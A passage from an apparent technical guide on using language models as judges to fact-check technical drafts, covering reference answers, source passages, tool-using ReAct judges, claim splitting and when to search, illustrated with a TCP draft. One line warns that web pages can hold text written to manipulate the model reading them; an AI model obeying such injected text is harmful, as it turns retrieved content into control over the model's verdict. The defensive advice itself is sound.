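Judges' verdicts were close to worthless when they had no reference and could not answer the question themselves. Giving them an expert's solution largely fixed this for all five judges. The small Qwen model with expert references sometimes gave better verdicts than GPT-4o without them. A reference written by the judge itself was no substitute for an expert's. When GPT-4o chose between two answers to questions it had got wrong, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own.

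These judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and some of the figures have wide margins (±0.14 for GPT-4o's 0.16). Current models would get far more of the questions right, but there is no obvious reason why their verdicts should be better on the questions they still get wrong. A builder can easily check whether a judge knows an answer by asking it the question without showing it the draft. If the judge answers that the largest unscaled TCP window is 32,767 bytes, its approval of that figure in a draft is not evidence that the figure is correct.

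### More judges, same gaps

Asking several judges helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much those mistakes overlap. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. That sounds small, but the usual formula for the effective number of independent measurements gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

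Because the ten judges were correlated, they provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

One cause may be that judges reward the same surface features. In an example from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), a model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China, with revenue growing 300% a year. Judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections. None mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

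The judges had the relevant knowledge. When Song and colleagues required each judge to write down what it knew about the subject before scoring, the ban came up, and Claude 4.5 Opus cut its score from 9.3 to 6.5. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into an advantage. The extra step can bring out knowledge that a judge would otherwise leave unused, but that knowledge may not affect the verdict.

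The study's wider claim, that agreement between judges mostly reflects surface features, has weaker support. The main evidence is that agreement fell when judges first wrote down what they knew. On texts by DeepSeek-R1, for example, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. But the judges also built their own scoring criteria from that knowledge, and using different criteria lowers agreement by itself. When judges wrote their criteria entirely independently, the correlation was only about 0.24. A fall in agreement also doesn't indicate which judge became more accurate.

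LLM judges agree with people more closely on factual questions than on subjective ones. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same items. On a factual rubric, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people themselves, compared with 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics.

Technical text also contains claims that no passage settles, such as whether a design is sound or an approach is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test included only pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred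 60% of the time. Two other frontier models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were near chance. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

The 77% estimate for human researchers is rough because it comes from comparing scores that different people gave to the two proposals. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The labels are preferences, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. Even with these caveats, the models don't look good at the task, and a builder would do better to have the judge check particular claims than to ask it whether the engineering in a draft is sound.

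### What the source adds

The most direct evidence on sources comes from Kumar and colleagues, who varied what the judge saw while keeping the judge and its instructions fixed. In one experiment, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims, 100 from each of eleven existing datasets. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

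The choice of judge mattered little compared with whether the judge was shown the document. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The best judge without the document still did far worse than the worst judge with it.

This experiment measured faithfulness to the document, so it overstates how poorly a judge without sources detects factual errors. A true claim counted as an error if the document did not support it, and a judge could not detect such errors without seeing the document. The result is still directly relevant to technical text, where the question is usually whether the draft agrees with the specification.

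Much of the benefit of showing the judge the source is fewer false alarms. On sentences from news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences but found slightly fewer of the errors. False alarms matter in a critique loop because a reviser may act on every complaint. In the same study, some drafts got worse when they were revised in response to complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the source.

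The gain in errors found is less certain. On RAGTruth, showing the judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91% when a small language model decided whether each complaint matched an error. Under a stricter rule that checked whether the text the judge quoted overlapped with a marked error, the judge already scored 95% without the source, and adding the source made no clear difference. Without the source, the judge had quoted so much of each answer that its quotations covered most of the errors, whether or not its complaints described them.

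There are other reasons for caution. Kumar and colleagues all work at a company, Hosho, and no person checked the automatic scoring. They derived many of their predictions from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves, and recorded their predictions in a private repository before the runs. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance. Most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed, so the theory can't be used to support the measurements. But they report the failed predictions in detail, which makes the measurements easier to trust.

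### How much of the source to include

A specification can run to a hundred pages, but the judge needs very little of it to check any one claim. In an experiment with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when the judge saw the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the team's own target. When they instead removed those sentences from the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

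Relevance matters more than length. Adding two to ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. When the true source was replaced with one from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true one. It also found more errors than with no source, but mainly because it flagged more of everything. A retrieval system that returns irrelevant documents when it finds nothing relevant can therefore do more harm than one that returns nothing.

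Supplying a very long source may not help the judge. On summaries of long documents, supplying the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues tried to fix this by having the judge restate the source first, but accuracy fell to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. For technical text, where a phrase like "at least" can determine whether a claim is true, quoting the original passage is safer than summarising it.

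One easy improvement was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by half a point. Telling the judge which kinds of fault counted also removed many false alarms but did not help it find more errors. Each result comes from a single run with one judge, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

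When the source is available, a builder could also replace the judge with an automatic factuality metric. Many of these metrics use a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Kumar and colleagues linked the claims in each answer to source sentences and used such a model to check the links. On RAGTruth, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, it barely distinguished false ones from correct ones, flagging 96% of the false and 92% of the correct, because it classified paraphrases as unsupported.

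*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found similar problems. The metrics disagreed with one another, and they underrated text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of its source. Technical writing often does both. A good explanation of TCP, for example, restates the specification in plainer words and combines facts from separate sections. These metrics may therefore give an accurate explanation a low score only because the writer didn't copy the source.

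### When a reference answer helps

Many builders already have reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that these helped a great deal. On news summaries, however, Kumar and colleagues found that a reference made the judge worse. With the article alone, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. It also erased 82% of the precision gained by showing the article. With only the summary, the judge scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither text.

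The likely reason is that a reference summary leaves things out, so the judge marks a correct sentence as unsupported when its support appears only in the article. The judge also seemed to rely on the summary even when it had both texts. The researchers guess that this is because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article, but they did not test it.

References also helped in this study on questions with a single correct answer. The judge reached 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source passage, and 0.645 with neither. Showing it both the passage and the reference also worked better than showing it the passage alone. Part of the advantage is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question will repeat the reference.

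A reference answer is useful when it is the only acceptable answer, but risky when it is one of many. For example, "What is the largest value of a 16-bit unsigned field?" has only one correct answer. "Explain how TCP controls the flow of data" can be answered correctly in many ways, so a judge shown a sample explanation would object to every correct fact that the sample omits.

The reference also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or had invalid reasoning. They then tested how different references affect a judge on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference, compared with 0.50 with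 a reference from an unrelated question. A model can therefore write the references, as long as someone checks them.

### Judges that override their evidence

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, so it did not need to know the truth. In many trials the false reference was a random name of the same type. For example, a question about a goalkeeper might get a reference naming someone who never played football. The team kept only false references that contradicted what the judge would have answered.

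| Judge | Original references, science questions | Random false references, science questions | Largest drop on any of the four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 points |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 points |
| Qwen 3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.8 points |

Judges most often failed by rejecting answers that plainly matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when a false reference agreed with the judge's own answer, which is good evidence that conflict between the two caused it. Larger models were not consistently better, and detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The two judges in the table that were least affected both reason before answering by default, so this weakness may be much smaller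 in current models.

It is debatable how bad this behaviour is for fact checking, since a builder would often want the judge to reject an absurd answer. It does harm when the reference is right and the judge's training is out of date. For example, a model trained before August 2022, when RFC 9293 replaced RFC 793 as the TCP specification, might reject a draft that correctly cites RFC 9293, even with the new document in front of it. The builder should state which source takes precedence and test whether the judge complies by including a few references that contradict the answers it gives without them.

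These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges often followed wrong references. The results probably differ because the errors in Krumdick's references were less obvious. Krumdick's team edited long worked solutions to hard problems and kept their style, so a judge had little reason to doubt them. Lee's team mostly saw failures when the reference was glaringly false. If so, judges are most likely to accept the subtle errors that a real reference would contain.

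### A record of replacements with gaps

Judges can also trust supplied evidence too much. The clearest case is a test by Shah and colleagues on 48 replaced RFCs. Judges that had done well with the documents alone did badly when they were also given an incomplete record of replacements. The test is also a good model for builders, because its design rules out several ways a judge could appear competent without checking anything.

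Each item asked which document specified some topic on a given date and supplied an answer that cited one RFC. There were four versions for each replacement:

| Version | The answer cites | Correct? | A judge that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, after its replacement | No | misses replacements |
| Control | The RFC that replaced it | Yes | objects to everything |
| Date control | The old RFC, on a date before its replacement | Yes | objects to any old document |
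| Decoy | A different RFC, which a newer one amended but left in force | Yes | objects whenever a newer document exists |

In a pilot, the date controls revealed that Qwen 2.5 32B was flagging old documents without comparing the dates. It caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the best models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one where a correct answer passed, cut those false alarms to 5.

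In the main experiment, the team presented the line from the incomplete record in four ways. The table shows how many of the 24 faults with a missing link each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
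| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the record listed the old RFC as in force, all four judges missed errors they had caught before, and none caught any new ones. For nearly all of the missed errors, the judges raised no complaint at all, so a person reading the critiques would have seen no sign of a problem. The drop recurred when the team deleted a different random half of the links, although the two sets overlapped.

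In the third column, the judges still missed most of the faults, even though "No replacement recorded" was a true statement about the record. Builders therefore can't prevent these misses just by keeping false statements out of the evidence.

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three judges, though the change for Claude was too small to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered only 5 of its 13 lost catches. The warning also brought back false alarms: GPT-5.5 and Gemini had flagged none of the 48 decoys with the "in force" line, but flagged 8 and 6 with the warning, as many as from the documents alone. The warning seems to have made these judges ignore the record, when ideally they would have weighed it against the documents.

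Shah and colleagues also tried adding "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a judge could give. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges rarely or never did. This suggests that Gemini, at least, had left some faults unreported because of the reply format. Adding such an option takes almost no effort.

It is unclear why the judges deferred to the record. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the record had gaps, so trusting it was reasonable. The judges may also have given a short explicit line more weight than an inference from two abstracts. The numbers are small and can depend heavily on which links are missing, as in the pilot, where Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the documents. The ranking of the judges is therefore unreliable, but the drop is hard to dismiss.

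When shown only the documents, the judges seem to have relied partly on how similar the two looked. When an RFC and its replacement had nearly the same title, all four judges caught at least 29 of 33 faults. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, but Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. The same judges would probably do worse on a collection where replacements look less like the originals.

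### Evidence for the TCP draft

For the five claims about TCP, a useful packet of evidence would fit on about a page:

| Claim in the draft | What to show the judge | What to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| The specification of TCP is RFC 793. | Titles and dates of RFC 793 and RFC 9293, and the "Obsoleted by" entry | The "Internet Standard" label on its own |
| The TCP header is at least 20 bytes long. | The header diagram and the definition of Data Offset | A summary that drops "at least" |
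| The unscaled window is at most 32,767 bytes. | The definition of the window field and the rule that it is unsigned | The introduction that gives the limit as 65,536 |
| Data reach the application in order. | The description of TCP's service to applications | A passage about segments arriving out of order, without its context |
| The checksum is optional over IPv4. | The checksum rule in RFC 9293 | The checksum rule for UDP |

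The last row shows the main risk of choosing passages by similarity. The false claim about the checksum is true of UDP, so a search for similar sentences may well return the UDP specification, which appears to confirm the claim. Each passage should include the name of its document and protocol, and the search should cover only documents about the protocol being described. When nobody knows in advance where the evidence is, the judge may have to search for it itself.

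For the first claim, a program should look up the citation before the judge sees it. If the record lists a replacement, the program can report the error directly. If it lists none, the results of the RFC test suggest giving the judge the documents without the line "no replacement recorded", since even when true, that line suppressed correct complaints. Without it, the judge will raise some false alarms about documents that a newer one has only amended, so the test set should include a few old but valid citations, such as the 1980 specification of UDP.

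A short list of verified values, such as 65,535 bytes for the window, would be a better reference for this draft than a sample description of TCP, because the judge might flag any true sentence missing from the sample. The instructions should also let the judge answer "the sources disagree" or "cannot tell".

TCP is so widely documented that a strong current judge can probably give the window size correctly without evidence. Evidence matters much more for an obscure protocol, an internal manual or a standard published after the judge's training, because the judge may lack the relevant facts and still produce a confident critique.

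## Let the judge look things up and run code

A search tool lets a judge find passages it wasn't given, and a code interpreter lets it calculate values instead of guessing them. Tools have usually made judges more accurate, but a better prompt sometimes gives most of the same gain. Many of the remaining mistakes happen after the judge has found the right evidence.

### A ReAct judge at work on the TCP draft

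In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced, the model writes a line of reasoning (the "thought") and then an action, such as a search query. A program carries out the action and adds the result (the "observation") to the model's input. These steps repeat until the model writes a verdict instead of an action.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge by how its state changes at each step. In a compact form:

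$$s_{t+1} = u\big(s_t,\, a_t,\, \Omega(a_t)\big)$$

The state $s_t$ is everything the judge has at step $t$, including the draft and all earlier results. The judge picks an action $a_t$ based on that state, the tool $\Omega$ returns a result, and $u$ adds the result to the state. After the last step, the judge bases its verdict on the final state. In a plain ReAct judge, one language model picks the actions and gives the verdict, and $u$ only appends text, so an irrelevant search result stays in the judge's input for the rest of the run.

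A run on the five-claim TCP draft might look like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft makes five claims. Check the citation first. | Look up RFC 793 in the RFC index | "Obsoleted by: RFC 9293" |
| 2 | Claim 1 is false. Use the current document for the rest. | Open the header format in RFC 9293 | The fixed header takes five 32-bit rows. The window is a 16-bit unsigned field. |
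| 3 | Claim 2 is true. Claim 3 needs the largest 16-bit unsigned value. | Run `2**16 - 1` | 65535 |
| 4 | Claim 3 is false. Claim 5 is about the checksum. | Search for "TCP checksum requirement" | The top result is the UDP specification, which lets the sender omit the checksum. |
| 5 | That is a different protocol. | Find "checksum" in RFC 9293 | The TCP checksum "is never optional". |
| 6 | Claim 5 is false. Claim 4 is left. | Find "in-order" in RFC 9293 | TCP provides a "reliable, in-order, byte-stream" service. |

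The judge then writes its critique:

> In claim 1, "RFC 793" should be "RFC 9293". The RFC index lists RFC 793 as obsolete.
> In claim 3, "32,767" should be "65,535". RFC 9293, section 3.1, defines the window as a 16-bit unsigned field.
> In claim 5, "is optional" should be "is mandatory". RFC 9293, section 3.1, requires the sender to generate the checksum and the receiver to check it.
> No error was found in claims 2 and 4.

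Each complaint refers to a specific passage, so a person can check it in a minute. Step 4 is the riskiest because a less careful judge could have stopped there and passed claim 5.

If the judge in step 3 had treated the field as signed, it would have run `2**15 - 1`, got 32,767 and wrongly concluded that the draft was correct. Running code checks the arithmetic, but the judge still has to read the specification to choose the right calculation.

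Some tool-using judges have less freedom to choose their actions. Some of the systems that You and colleagues describe follow fixed rules (they always look up citations and always run code in an interpreter), and others search only when the evidence they already have looks weak. A fixed rule is better for RFC numbers because there is no choice to make.

### Splitting a text into claims

The TCP draft is unusually easy to check because each sentence makes one claim. Ordinary technical prose packs several claims into a sentence and relies on words like "it" and "this field". *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known search-based checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses a language model to split the text into single facts and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. The model then drops facts irrelevant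 to the request, searches the web for the others and decides whether the results support each one.

The usual summary of such a check is factual precision, which *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

$A_y$ is the set of claims in text $y$, and $C$ is the source of evidence, such as Wikipedia. Factual precision is a property of the text, unlike the precision of a critique. Two of the five claims in the TCP draft are true, so its factual precision is 0.4.

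Deleting the three false claims would raise the score to 1.0, because the formula ignores omissions. It also ignores importance and relevance, so a wrong window size counts as much as a wrong publication month, and true filler raises the score. The SAFE paper partly addresses omissions by adding a recall term. If $S$ claims are supported and a reader wants about $K$ of them, recall is $\min(S/K, 1)$, and the final score combines precision and recall as an F1. With $K = 5$, the original draft scores 0.40, the cut draft 0.57 and a fully corrected one 1.0. This ranks the drafts correctly, but deleting false claims still raises the score, and recall counts true claims whether or not they are the ones the reader needed.

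*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) makes another change by extracting only claims that evidence could verify. This suits technical writing, which mixes facts with advice and opinion. Otherwise, the judge would search for evidence that "Most engineers find the state diagram confusing" and probably mark the claim as unsupported.

The measured score also depends on the checker's own error rates. Take a checker that flags 75% of false claims and 20% of true ones. A text that is 90% true will score

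$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.745$$

and a perfect text only 0.80. So the checker shrinks a ten-point difference in accuracy to five and a half points, and nobody should read its output as the actual share of true statements.

Splitting text into claims can create errors. If the splitter drops the opening phrase from "Without window scaling, the window is at most 65,535 bytes," a true statement becomes false, and the critique will include a correction that the text doesn't need. Conditions, exceptions and words like "at least" are most likely to be lost, and protocol descriptions contain many of them. A simple precaution is to show the judge the original sentence next to each extracted claim.

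One search query is often too few. In *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), a judge wrote a query, summarised up to three results, noted what was still missing and used that note to write the next query. It based the first query on the question alone, without assuming that the answer was correct. This is sensible for technical text too, because a query worded like a false claim may find pages that seem to support it.

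Three graduate researchers labelled answers to two sets of questions for comparison with the judges' verdicts. On one set, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, and its agreement with the researchers rose from a kappa of 0.38 without search to 0.70 with it. Without search, the judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. Search helped less where the judge's training already covered the material. On trivia questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with a reference-based grader rose or fell by no more than two points.

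### The Cambridge and Apple experiments

The fullest comparison of plain and tool-using judges on several kinds of content is by Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their judge picked the better of two answers, so chance was 50%. It worked in these steps:

1. A language model answered set questions about each response, such as whether it might benefit from running code. The replies determined which tools to run.
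2. The chosen tools ran on each response. The fact checker followed SAFE but skipped the relevance filter. The code checker used OpenAI's code interpreter, which could write and run its own tests. The maths checker used the same interpreter with instructions to verify calculations.
3. A language model read all the tool results and chose a winner.
4. If no tool seemed useful for either response, the system returned the verdict of an ordinary judge. If a tool seemed useful for only one of the two, a coin flip decided between this fallback and the full procedure.

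For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 prompts, and the researchers put one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, into one answer of each pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right answer on this test and on two others. The simple prompt asked the judge only to pick the better text, while the elaborate one gave fuller instructions and had the judge write its own answer first.

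| Test | Prompt | Plain judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Elaborate | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Elaborate | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | Elaborate | 88% | 93% |

The effect is large in the first row and tiny in the second almost entirely because the plain judge changed. The tool-using judge was almost the same system in both. Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs and changed only the fallback, which was used on about 2% of this test. A longer prompt raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78% without search, and search added perhaps two points more. Having the judge write its own answer is therefore worth trying before building a search pipeline.

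Tools made the clearest difference in programming. Each pair contained a known correct solution and a GPT-4 solution that had failed its tests. All the judges without tools did worse than chance, choosing the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time. They may have preferred the style of GPT-4's code. Running the programs largely fixed this, even for the older GPT-3.5, whose accuracy as a judge rose from 31% to 71%.

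The maths results conflict. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the tool-using judges scored only about 56%, and the plain judge with the elaborate prompt did better than all of them. The researchers checked these problems by hand and found just two wrong labels, so labelling errors don't explain the poor result. On the 483 problems of RewardMATH, tools helped with either prompt. On easy programming tasks, where plain GPT-4 judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered scores by up to nine points, possibly because of noise from the interpreter.

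The fallback mostly worked. On chat and safety questions, the system returned the plain judge's verdict 74% of the time and lost less than two points overall. The team also read 30 cases from this set in which the judge had used tools and got the answer wrong. In 9 of them, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18, the plain judge was also wrong.

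Turning on search and code execution in GPT-4o without the surrounding procedure did not notably improve results on any test. With the elaborate prompt, the judge also often failed to give its verdict in a usable form.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones use tools much better. A critique loop also needs the judge to locate errors, while the factual test only requires it to choose the better text.

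### Newer tool-using judges

The closest comparison from 2026 is *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues), in which judges checked the work of AI agents on web research, file and database tasks, and office software. With tools, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The web research tasks are the closest to fact checking. For those tasks, the table uses the published error rates to show how often each judge rejected wrong items and how often it accepted correct ones. The averages don't show these two rates separately, and the difference matters for a critique loop.

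| Judge and task | Wrong items rejected, no tools | Wrong items rejected, with tools | Correct items accepted, no tools | Correct items accepted, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, broad search | 60% | 82% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini, deep search | 61% | 63% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, broad search | 56% | 59% | 70% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep search | 79% | 64% | 51% | 83% |

Balanced accuracy improved by six to nine points in every row. But DeepSeek's deep-search gain came entirely from accepting more correct items, and it also accepted more wrong ones than before. A builder who mainly wants fewer false alarms would welcome that change, but one who wants to find errors might not, and F1 alone would not show it. About two thirds of the deep-search items were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of about 80. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5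 scored 80 or 81 without tools, so their scores are very little evidence of whether they can catch errors.

The broad-search labels came from a majority vote of six models, so the deep-search labels, which people assigned, deserve more trust.

Shi and colleagues also built a ReAct version of their judge. On broad search, GPT-5-mini scored 51 with it and 61 with no tools. In all four search comparisons, the ReAct version also scored lower than their main version, which lets the model call tools without writing out a thought each time. It did better on some of the office tasks. ReAct is still the easiest pattern to understand and audit, but it's doubtful that current models need the written thoughts.

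Judges do much better when people tell them exactly what to verify. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), each of 130 research tasks had its own checking program, with an average of 50 criteria. The program extracted statements from an answer and had a model compare them with the cited web pages. Human reviewers found the program's judgments 99% correct. Building the tasks and programs took more than 1,000 hours of labour, which makes sense for a benchmark or a document type that recurs every week, but not for a single article.

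Without such preparation, results can be poor. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, and the most accurate one, GPT-5.3-codex, reached only 47.5% on the finished reports. The judges found failures of grounding and faithfulness substantially harder to detect than errors in the structure of tool calls. The survey by You and colleagues finds no uniform advantage for judges that use tools or several checking steps. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct choices, the best multi-step judge scored 66.7% and the other four scored between 45% and 52%, while an ordinary reasoning judge scored 67.7%. The systems used different and mostly small models, so this comparison is a weak test of the tools themselves.

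### How tool-using judges fail

Most judge failures in *AJ-Bench* happened after the search. For DeepSeek on deep-search tasks, about 4% of the mistakes came from not calling a needed tool, 2% from calling the wrong one, 40% from misreading what the tool returned, and 54% from reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one file-sorting task, the judge worked out the correct, strict reading of the instructions but passed the work because a looser reading was "defensible". More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini did better at medium effort than at low, but high effort brought no further gain on average.

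Missing searches are rarer in that breakdown, but harder to notice. A judge that is confident the window limit is 32,767 bytes is unlikely to look it up, and its critique won't show that it skipped the search. Requiring a lookup for claims with numbers, versions or citations is safer than letting the judge decide when to search.

The judge may also accept a bad source. The fact checker that Findeis and colleagues built relies only on the language model's reading of the search results to prevent this. Four decades of tutorials cite RFC 793, so a search to check the TCP draft could easily return five that agree with each other. Restricting the search to the RFC Editor's site solves the problem in this case, but an official record can also mislead if it is incomplete, as the tests on replaced RFCs showed. Web pages can also contain text written to manipulate the model that reads them, so the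 judge should always treat what it retrieves as evidence and not as instructions.

Search results also change over time. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, repeated 4,000 searches after about three months, and fewer than half of the top results overlapped. The judge's error rate hardly changed on these general-knowledge questions. Still, a critique should record the passage it relied on as well as the web address, so that readers can check it later.

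### When a search is worth making

Searching for everything can lower accuracy. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe 500 people, places and other entities with and without web search. The utility of a search is the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{search}}(x) - s_{\text{no search}}(x)$$

If the answer was already perfect, $\Delta$ can only be zero or negative. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the answers with low or middling factuality but worsened 32% of the good ones. Always searching raised its average score from 0.61 to 0.76. When search was optional, the model used it for only 30% of the entities and scored 0.72.

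GPT-5.5's average score barely rose, from 0.85 without search to 0.86 with it. Taking the better of its two answers each time would have given 0.94, which suggests that search helped on some entities and hurt on others. Part of that gap is probably luck, since picking the better of two imperfect attempts raises the score even when search makes no difference. These experiments tested models that answer questions, with an LLM judge scoring factuality, so they are only indirect evidence about judging. But search carries the same risk for a judge. If the judge already knows the correct window size, it gains nothing from searching and may find a page that leads it to a wrong answer.

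One compromise is to search only when the judge is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge first gives a verdict from memory, and a program calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict is accepted. Otherwise the judge searches and tries again, and if the uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the case goes to a person. Badshah and colleagues used labelled examples to set both thresholds so that the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong would stay below a chosen limit.

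When up to 20% of verdicts were allowed to be wrong, adding search let the small judge Qwen3-8B decide 82% of one set of questions, up from 7%. The observed error rate stayed within the limit in every test. But a 20% limit is far too loose for a technical manual, and at 5% the same judge could decide almost none of those questions. Search also made the judge more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases. The formal guarantee covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments chose the best pair from many, which requires a stricter correction. The judge doesn't search when it is confident, so it will be wrong more often than the average suggests on misconceptions it holds confidently, which a draft is likely to share.

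Cost is the other reason to limit searches. Wu and colleagues report $0.94 for search and $5.80 for the whole task, or about a cent per entity, when GPT-5.5 decided whether to search. Checking each claim separately multiplies the work. The fact checker from Cambridge and Apple allowed up to three searches per claim, and each claim also needs model calls to rewrite it, compose the queries and reach a verdict. At five model calls per claim, a page with 40 claims could take 200 model calls and 120 searches. Many claims on a technical page concern the same document, which makes it easy to reduce the cost. The judge can fetch RFC 9293 once and check all five TCP claims against it.

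### Claims that a tool can and cannot settle

Tools are most useful for claims that have a definite answer in a document or a computation.

| Kind of claim | What a tool can do |
|---|---|
| Citation, version or date | Settle it by looking in an authoritative index |
| Constant, limit or required behaviour | Settle it from the current specification |
| Arithmetic or unit conversion | Settle it by calculation, if the inputs are right |
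| "This code prints 7" | Settle it by running the code in the stated version |
| "This code works for every input" | Disprove it with one failing case, but seldom prove it |
| "This method is twice as fast" | Test it on one machine, which may differ from the author's |
| Reason for a design decision | Find a document that gives the reason |
| Causal explanation | Find evidence, but rarely enough to decide |
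| Unpublished result | Nothing, without the author's data |

A judge can only partly check claims about design reasons by searching. According to RFC 9293, the principal reason for TCP's three-way handshake is to keep old duplicate connection requests from causing confusion. A judge can verify that the document gives this reason, which is enough for most readers. If a draft gives a reason that no document mentions, a search can't show whether that reason influenced the designers.

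A lookup is usually not enough to verify a causal claim. "Oversized buffers caused the delays on this network" may be consistent with everything published about buffers and still be wrong, because the actual cause could have been a faulty cable. The judge can check that large buffers can cause delays, but it should report that it checked only this.

For unpublished results, an empty search is not evidence of an error. If an engineer's draft reports 3% packet loss in last week's test, the judge will find nothing online. The correct verdict is "cannot tell", with a request for the measurements.

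## Read the scores of a multi-attribute reward model

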